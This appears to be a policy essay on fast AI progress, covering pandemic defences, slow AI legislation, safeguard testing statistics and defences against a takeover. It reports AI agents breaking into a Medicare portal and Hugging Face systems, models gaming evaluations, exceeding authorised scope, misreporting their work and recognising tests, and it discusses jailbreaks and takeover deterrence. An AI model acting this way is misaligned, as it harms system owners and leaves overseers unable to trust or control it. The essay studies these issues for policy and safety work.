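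Buterin gives the three factors as rough guesses. The fourfold figure for air is reasonable for a shared room, given the formula above and the result from Lima, but it is demanding for society as a whole. If 20% of transmission happens at close range, where room air matters little, a fourfold cut requires air cleaning to stop 94% of the remaining transmission. If the close-range share is 30%, even perfectly clean air cuts total transmission only 3.3-fold.

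The figure for quarantine depends on how early people find out they are infected. If a third of transmission happens before a test can detect the infection, quarantine can cut transmission at most threefold, and only if everyone isolates perfectly from then on. Achieving this also requires cheap tests that run in the background and warn people within hours, which hardly anyone has today. The immune booster would be a new medical product, so it would need its own trials.

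Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, but clean air and quarantine may prevent some of the same transmission. Suppose a quarter of transmission happens at home, and both measures work only outside it. Clean air could then cut transmission at most fourfold, with or without quarantine. Adding the immune booster would bring the total to at most 6-fold, instead of 18-fold. Filters in homes would reduce the transmission there, but every household would need one.

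Full adoption is an even bigger assumption. If a measure cuts transmission f-fold where people use it, and it covers a share a of all transmission, the fraction that remains is

1 − a(1 − 1/f)

The table applies this to Buterin's three factors, and still assumes no overlap.

| Adoption of each measure | Clean air | Quarantine | Immune booster | Combined cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18-fold |
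| 90% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 11-fold |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 7.3-fold |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9-fold |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5-fold |

Most of the benefit is lost as adoption falls from 100% to 80%. Even so, a 2.9-fold cut would have been about enough to stop the original Covid virus, which each infected person passed to roughly 2.5 to 3 others. The 1.5-fold cut at 20% adoption is slightly larger than the 29% reduction that turned a million-fold rise into a thousand-fold one. So Buterin's measures could be very valuable even if his headline number is several times too high.

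Buterin acknowledged that many of his countermeasures may be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argued that if the most powerful AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the next most powerful can install lamps and filters in buildings. This is a fair reply to *AI 2027*, but it doesn't help if AI makes pathogens easier to produce before it makes buildings easier to refit. Respirators can be used without refitting buildings. If half of all people wore one whenever they met others, and each respirator cut the virus passing through it tenfold in both directions, transmission would fall about 3.3-fold, slightly more than all three of Buterin's measures achieve at half adoption. People take masks off to eat and at home, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

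## How quickly can laws and public institutions respond?

Stockpiling respirators or making every DNA supplier screen its orders requires a government decision, and the longer that decision takes, the less time is left to prepare. Governments can decide within days, as many did when Covid-19 spread in March 2020. But the European Union took more than five years to gain enforceable powers over the companies that build the most capable AI models.

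### The EU AI Act and the American state laws

According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Member governments agreed their position in December 2022 and reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

Most of the EU's AI Act did not apply when it became law. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, had legal duties from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission says that during that year its AI Office received information from developers and discussed how they should comply.

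Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers took effect 63 months after the AI Act was proposed. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them during the negotiations. The powers took effect 44 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

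The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, lending or critical infrastructure, were also due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gave itself more time.

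Regulators also need enough staff to use their legal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amending law also gives the Office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request about a system that only the Office supervises. Waiting for that reply could take up two-thirds of a six-month window.

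American states have moved faster. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage severe risks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028, so a one-year window that opened in December 2026 would close before the first audit.

### What made some governments fast

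The EU passed its amendment to the AI Act much faster than it passed the Act itself. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force 250 days later, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. A deadline that everyone could see probably helped, since missing it would have left companies with duties they had no agreed way to meet.

The same amendment contains a quick response to a new harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexual images made with its Grok tool. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it could act at once because it already had powers under an older law, the Digital Services Act. Parliament then used the negotiations to add a ban on AI systems that produce such images without consent, according to Mondaq's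 *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). This avoided the new proposal that a separate law would have required. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than 11 months after the investigation opened.

The fastest responses came in early 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. England's first lockdown became law on 26 March, three days after the prime minister announced it, because a public health act from 1984 already let the health secretary make such rules and ask Parliament to approve them afterwards. The UK's Coronavirus Act took six days from introduction to royal assent. In the United States, senators published a first version of the CARES Act on 19 March, and the president signed it on 27 March. It provided about $2 trillion, and no senator voted against it.

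These governments had existing powers they could use immediately, or a crisis so visible that opponents stopped objecting. But the WHO had declared an emergency on 30 January, eight weeks before the British and American laws passed. Cases that double every five days grow more than 2,000-fold in eight weeks. Most of the delay came before anyone introduced a bill, so the six-day figure leaves it out. The delay could be longer for AI, because the early warnings may be test scores, which alarm far fewer people than full hospitals.

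Agreements are also quicker to reach when few people have to sign them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight of AI. They signed it 17 days after Amodei publicly appealed to pace AI development. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

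| Measure | Counted from | Counted to | Time taken | Windows it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products | proposal | rules apply | 87 months | none |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk AI | proposal | rules apply | 79 months | none |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | proposal | enforcement powers | 63 months | none |
| RAISE Act | passage by legislature | takes effect | 19 months | three years |
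| EU ban on sexual images made without consent | investigation of X | ban applies | under 11 months | three years, one year |
| Amendment to the AI Act | proposal | entry into force | 8 months | three years, one year |
| CARES Act | WHO emergency | signature | 8 weeks | all three |
| White House accord | Amodei's appeal | signature | 17 days | all three |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how slow the AI Act was, since legislators deliberately gave companies time to prepare. It also makes the RAISE Act look faster than it was, because the count leaves out the time before the legislature voted. Even so, if a government started drafting a law like the AI Act when it received a usable warning, the law would not be in force by the end of a three-year window.

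### What speed cost

The White House accord is voluntary, so companies that break it face no legal penalty. It is weakest when people would most need it, which is when a company thinks that keeping its promise would let a rival get ahead. Its supporters could say that it covers American companies that no federal law yet required to accept auditors.

Emergency laws can be binding, but legislators have little time to find mistakes in them. The CARES Act created a programme of loans to small businesses that opened a week after the president signed it, and lenders relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration estimated that over $200 billion of the agency's pandemic aid, at least 17% of the total, might have gone to fraudsters. The agency's own estimate was $36 billion. In Britain, prosecutors reviewed the first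 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong.

Even the EU's eight-month amendment involved shortcuts. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) notes that the Commission made no separate impact assessment and held quite brief consultations. The Commission had argued that the changes were technical, but some of those affected disputed this.

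Governments may be right to act quickly even if they make more mistakes. A loan that arrives after a business has closed is useless, however carefully someone checked the application. But a mistake in a rule about AI could be harder to correct than a mistake in a loan. If a government hurriedly banned the use of AI to search for software flaws, hospitals would probably obey the ban while criminals kept searching.

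### How long it took to notice the Medicare breach

A government can respond only to events it knows about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to reconstruct what happened next. The dates below are in Australian time, which is why some other accounts put the breach on 18 June.

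| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
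| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

The breach seems to have done little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information, and the agency rated the impact as low. But the portal stayed open to the same attack for 88 days, and METR found that AI's time horizon had recently been doubling in about that time.

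OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It discovered the breach only when it went back through billions of agent runs, and then waited at least 29 days to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

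The government's own delays were shorter but would matter more in a faster attack. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the flaw after the weekend. The agency did not think to involve the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it.

A reporting deadline would have removed part of the delay. IFP describes a bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If Australia had had such a rule, with the 72 hours counted from when OpenAI recorded the breach, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that. The details of a reporting law also matter. IFP points out that neither the RAISE Act nor California's similar law, SB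 53, would have made OpenAI disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since shortened both delays without a new law. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it now monitors models in real time during training, and that it told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. But OpenAI made these changes after a public scandal, and the next company might not have had one to prompt it. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, and Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) says the government was preparing AI laws for 2027, which would be too late for a six-month window that opened with the June breach.

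### Ordinary policymaking or new government capacity?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should prepare for AI misuse through ordinary policymaking. They favour policies that build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people who find flaws in public systems, use AI to test the defences of schools and power grids, and track dangerous biological materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

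They contrast this with "extraordinary" intervention, which they identify by three features. It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through emergency declarations. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. They give an example from the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

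Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restricting AI models gains a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. The lags described earlier support this. But the two fastest actions in the table were a law that Congress passed during an obvious crisis and an accord that needed only a few signatures. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policymaking is normally slow, which they blame on veto points that have accumulated over decades. They note that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing.

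Their programme therefore fits a three-year window much better than a six-month one. Some parts need no new law, since an agency can already test its own systems or order an urgent patch, as CISA did with OpenSSH. But requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders would need legislation, which might take longer than the window. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that this is a reason to begin now, and that a later emergency order would not make a hospital's old computers safer.

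In a July 2026 letter, over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to pace automated AI research. IFP responded with 23 proposals for building the government's capacity before companies fully automate that research. One would give CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year, 184 staff and a direct line to a senior official. CAISI could then place staff inside AI companies, which might have revealed the Hugging Face attack sooner. Another would spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens in sewage, travellers and clinics. Together, these two proposals would cost less a year than a ten-thousandth of what the CARES Act cost.

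Among IFP's other plans, a national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software would last three years, and a project to rewrite important software in a memory-safe language is meant to finish before 2030. IFP also wants technology to verify that rival companies and countries keep to limits on AI development, a field in which it says barely 50 people work. A government could count on having any of these within a one-year window only if it had started well before the warning.

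There may be little time to prepare. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which gave the United States around four months. IFP was writing after July, and by 29 September anyone could download GLM-5.3. If Anthropic was right that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the United States had at most about two months.

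Both positions favour resilience, and IFP also says it wants to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse. They differ mainly on whether the government should prepare to steer AI companies away from the riskiest research. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that each restriction would lead to another. IFP replies, in effect, that if politicians have no plan ready when a disaster happens, they will improvise something worse, such as a ban on new data centres.

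### Rules that take effect at a trigger

Legislators can avoid some of this conflict by passing rules in advance that apply only if a specified event occurs. IFP proposes that CAISI write conditional guidelines, with thresholds for dangerous levels of automated research. Crossing a threshold would prompt the government and companies to consider moving staff and computing power from that research to safety work, defences and useful applications. CAISI could start before Congress acts, but companies could ignore the guidelines unless a law backed them.

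A law with such a trigger would be less extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria than an emergency order with the same content. Congress would have debated it in the normal way, and the trigger could require evidence of danger. If the danger came from a company's agents repeatedly breaking into other people's systems, the law would also place the burden on the company responsible.

Passing a law early, to take effect when a trigger occurs, removes drafting and voting from the lead time L, but not the time needed to notice the trigger or the time companies are given to comply. For general-purpose models, the AI Act allowed two years between entry into force and enforcement. If the same delay followed a trigger, enforcement would begin after a one-year window had closed.

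The European Commission proposed tying the start of the EU's high-risk AI rules to the readiness of standards and other compliance tools. The rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that these were ready, or 12 months after for AI in products, with final deadlines in case that never happened. Small firms liked the link to standards, according to Niestadt, while a technology industry group wanted fixed dates. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* described the Commission's version as a "moving target" for businesses. Legislators chose fixed dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

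That trigger would have depended on how ready the regulators were, not on how dangerous AI had become, so a fast takeoff would not have brought the rules forward. A trigger based on danger is harder to write, because someone has to measure the danger and then be willing to announce it. METR could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO had clear authority to declare an emergency but did not do so until 138 days after the first report.

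Emergency rules also take time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) sets faster procedures for approving certain products, including protective equipment, during an emergency in the EU's internal market. It entered into force in November 2024 but applied only from 29 May 2026, so officials could not have used it in an emergency in 2025.

Legislators could reduce the risk of a late or mistaken declaration by requiring less evidence for mild measures than for drastic ones. A single test result could oblige a company to report to CAISI within 72 hours and let CAISI's staff examine the model, since a false alarm would do little harm. Stopping a training run would need stronger evidence and a decision by a named official within days.

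## Can safeguards be tested while models change every few months?

A rule triggered by a test result is useful only if someone runs the test in time. AI companies have the same timing problem with their safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or using a second system to monitor it. They can't know how well a safeguard works until someone has tried to make it fail, and by then they may have a new model.

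OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows the steps involved in testing a safeguard. The company first had to define the failure it wanted to prevent, an agent attacking the systems around a hacking exercise instead of solving the exercise. It then took the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added decoy targets that an agent had no legitimate reason to touch. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra, which had further training in staying within its limits, never did.

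OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks (prompts that once got past a model's safeguards) to check that they still fail. Finally, automated classifiers monitor Astra's reasoning and actions in real use and stop anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI published the decoy results 50 days after the attack ended.

### Test cycles and sample sizes

A six-month window has room for three eight-week cycles of testing, fixing and retesting, or thirteen two-week cycles. If each cycle halved how often a safeguard fails, three cycles would cut the failure rate to an eighth of its starting level, and thirteen would cut it to about one eight-thousandth. Later cycles would probably cut it by less than half, because testers tend to find the easy failures first.

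Running the tests may be the quickest part of a testing cycle. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up access to the model, repair broken tasks and check suspicious runs by hand.

The number of tests also matters. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, known as the 95% upper bound:

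p ≈ 3/n

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

If each trial takes an hour and a company can run 1,000 at once, 30,000 trials take 30 hours. If each trial is a two-day task for an agent, the same 30,000 take 60 days. One failure among them raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the company changes the model or the safeguard, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

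The formula assumes the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same test often aren't. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If safeguards behave similarly, running 100 scenarios 300 times each gives not much more information than 100 independent trials, even though there are 30,000 runs. The upper bound would then be closer to 3% than to 1 in 10,000.

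Running more trials also doesn't help if the test conditions differ from real ones. Thirty thousand perfect runs on half-hour tasks are weak evidence of how an agent will behave on the third day of a long project.

### Measurements that fall behind

How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on what the model could do without it, so testers have to measure capability too. One of the most widely cited measures is METR's time horizon, which METR estimates by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where it crosses 50%. The best models are now close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In March, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, few results show where the curve crosses 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

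Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because METR no longer had to fit the curve to a few failures on easy tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to just over 7 hours.

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that the model exploited flaws in the test environment, or used forbidden strategies, more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Its 50% horizon depends on how one counts those attempts:

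- about 11 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's normal practice
- about 71 hours if METR leaves them out, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work)
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. At the 89-day doubling time, going from 11 hours to 270 would take more than a year, so the figures are too far apart to show whether Sol was on trend or far ahead of it. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was reasonable, but relying on the trend is riskiest when progress is accelerating, which is also when accurate measurement would be most useful.

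Longer tasks would help, but they take time to prepare. METR usually times tasks by paying experts to complete them, and a 200-hour task would occupy an expert for five working weeks.

New models also arrive quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's Capabilities Index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. An eight-week test cycle that started the day a model took the lead would therefore usually end after another model had overtaken it. This is a bigger problem for outside testers, who have to keep up with every company, than for a company that tests only its own models. By August 2026, METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

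### A slow test in biology

Some questions need experiments with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn standard techniques without a teacher. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

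Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the tasks were pooled, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

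The result is modestly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which did well on written biology tests but did not make many beginners competent in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about later models. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Between the end of the trial and that date, METR's time horizon doubled about twice at the 89-day pace.

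The trial took almost eight months from first session to publication, so it would not fit in a six-month window. Researchers could shorten this by preparing the analysis in advance and giving early results to governments. If they reported two weeks after the eight weeks of laboratory work ended, the trial would take ten weeks, plus the time to recruit participants and equip a laboratory. Much of the laboratory work could not be shortened, because beginners need time to learn and cells need time to grow.

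### When test results changed a release

Incomplete testing can still change a company's decisions. OpenAI based its August warning about Astra on evaluations from only the previous few days. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It released Astra 27 days after the warning.

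During those weeks, OpenAI had to improve a test as well as the safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks using known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. OpenAI then classified the model as critical.

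OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement for a few months, but other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Two days before the release, OpenAI was still running a new round of attempts to break these safeguards.

OpenAI could move this fast partly because it was willing to block too much. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A company with little time can start with strict safeguards and loosen them as more results come in. Strict safeguards might also interrupt defenders' own security work.

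Tests also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model exceeded its authorised scope and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

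Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. A good result for one version therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, even when the same company trains both and pays close attention to the problem.

Fast testing is much better at catching common problems than rare ones. If a new model misbehaves in 15% of runs and its predecessor did so in 5%, about 140 independent runs of each will usually reveal the difference. A company could complete those runs within days. But ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs.

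Stopping a release also does not prevent harm during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's tests, so a company may need safeguards in place before it tests whether a model is dangerous.

### Can AI do the testing?

AI could speed up much of this work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The researchers scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the two models it closed. Two people closed 23% of the gap in seven days, while the Claude copies closed 97% in a further five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

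The success only partly carried over to new settings. The best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic cautioned that it had tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

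A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and flattery. Each copy proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, checked its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The fixes also worked on a test the copies had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

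The AI researchers also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human methods averaged 20%, though the best human idea came much closer. The comparison favours the AI, because the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI's figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a company could afford to run many more of them.

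The experiment most relevant to a fast takeoff tested whether a weaker model could help make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. At that pace, more than 70 such efforts could run one after another in six months.

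This result is promising, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did. The stronger model was also only two points ahead on Epoch's index, or about two months of progress based on the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a fast takeoff, the capability gap could be much larger, especially if a company used an older, trusted model to check its newest one.

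Automation mostly speeds up the middle of the testing cycle. Suppose a team takes two weeks to define a failure and build the tests, four weeks to run them and find a fix, and two weeks to decide what the results mean. If AI cuts the middle four weeks to three days, the cycle still takes 31 days, so six months allows five full cycles instead of three. Completing thirteen, or one every two weeks, would require AI to do much of the remaining work as well.

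### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI expect the worst mistakes in that remaining work. They distinguish tasks with clear measures of success, such as raising a benchmark score, from tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding whether that score is evidence about a much more capable model. An AI trained to win human approval may produce research whose remaining errors are the ones people are least likely to notice. A company could then release a dangerous model because it believed a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if no AI had tried to deceive it.

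Running many tests may not prevent a dangerous flaw from being missed if the tests share a weakness. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing the flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 1% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, and that assumption would make them all miss the flaw, the chance of missing it is at least 1%. AI researchers that are copies of one model might be particularly likely to share such assumptions.

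Chen and colleagues largely accept this objection, which is partly why they chose problems with existing benchmarks. They also warn that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they are too new or were too rare in weaker models, and that others may appear only during work that lasts for days. Safety research could therefore progress more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. The team confirmed that the AI systems doing the research cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), but none of the methods it reported came from those attempts. It cautioned that cheating might be harder to catch in a model that pursued high scores more persistently.

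A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in them, only 3,000 of 30,000 runs without a failure are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the runs give no meaningful bound.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. It still found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested the company would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The fall from 56% to zero in OpenAI's decoy test could therefore mean that Astra is better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or that it is better at recognising tests.

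Testers can reduce this uncertainty. In their experiment on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would give the model a reason to hide its intentions there. But METR thinks outsiders can't settle the question by testing a finished model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who might get that access.

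Monitoring real use avoids the artificial conditions of tests and provides far more data. At a million uses a day, a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses happens about 100 times a day, so a company with good monitoring could find it almost at once. This is sensible for failures that the company can stop or reverse, but for a failure that could cause a catastrophe the first time it happens, the company has to rely on the tests it ran beforehand.

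## Can defenders use the same AI to catch up?

If a dangerous model gets past its tests, people have to rely on defences outside the company that built it. AI could help build those too, as Vitalik Buterin argued in his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*. In the ending he criticised, a fictional company called OpenBrain wrongly believes its AI is safe. The AI gains control of the world and kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

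Buterin objected that in the scenario's ending, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. The same ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so he thought that, on the scenario's own assumptions, the second-strongest AI could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by 2030.

He thought a high chance of an attack partly failing could deter an AI that was already in a powerful position, though he didn't expect people to win a war against it. Suppose the AI values its current position at 80% of full control and expects to lose everything if an attack fails. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. Defences that cut that chance from 95% to 75% would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed. Deterrence works much less well if the AI expects people to shut it down anyway, because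 then it has little to lose.

Buterin named three preconditions for defences to work on a large scale:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's defences at once and disable them.
- The leading AI doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

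He thought the first could go either way, depending on what technology police forces and governments choose over the next few years. He spent much of the essay arguing against the many people who treat the other two as lost causes.

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong with his comments, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He accepted that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's clean strike, and that a rival with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular plan, such as a bioweapon. But he thought surviving the first strike would not be enough. Even if France protected its power grid from hackers, for example, it would still have to beat an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies.

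### Is the second-strongest AI close enough?

Kokotajlo expected that by 2028 the leading companies would be buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors, so there might not be an independent second-strongest AI. He feared that even a rival only six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could sabotage the rival's countermeasures or think of a strategy it had missed.

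Tom Davidson replied that six months matters little if both an AI takeover and the rollout of physical defences take years. Whether he is right depends on what the attack involves. If the attack takes A months, the defence takes D months and the defenders start six months later, they finish in time only if

D + 6 ≤ A

Suppose the attacker needs three years to build factories and weapons, while the defenders start six months later and need two years to prepare. The defenders finish six months before the attacker. But if the attack needs only software and takes three months, it is over before the defenders start. Davidson's reply is therefore convincing for a takeover by force but much weaker for one by hacking or persuasion.

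A rival that stays six months behind the leader can also fall further behind in capability. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth accelerates, a small lead widens. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as a rival following the same path six months later. In the earlier five-doubling example, where the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable after one year, twice as capable after 18 months and almost 9 times as capable when the fifth doubling ends, just after 23 months.

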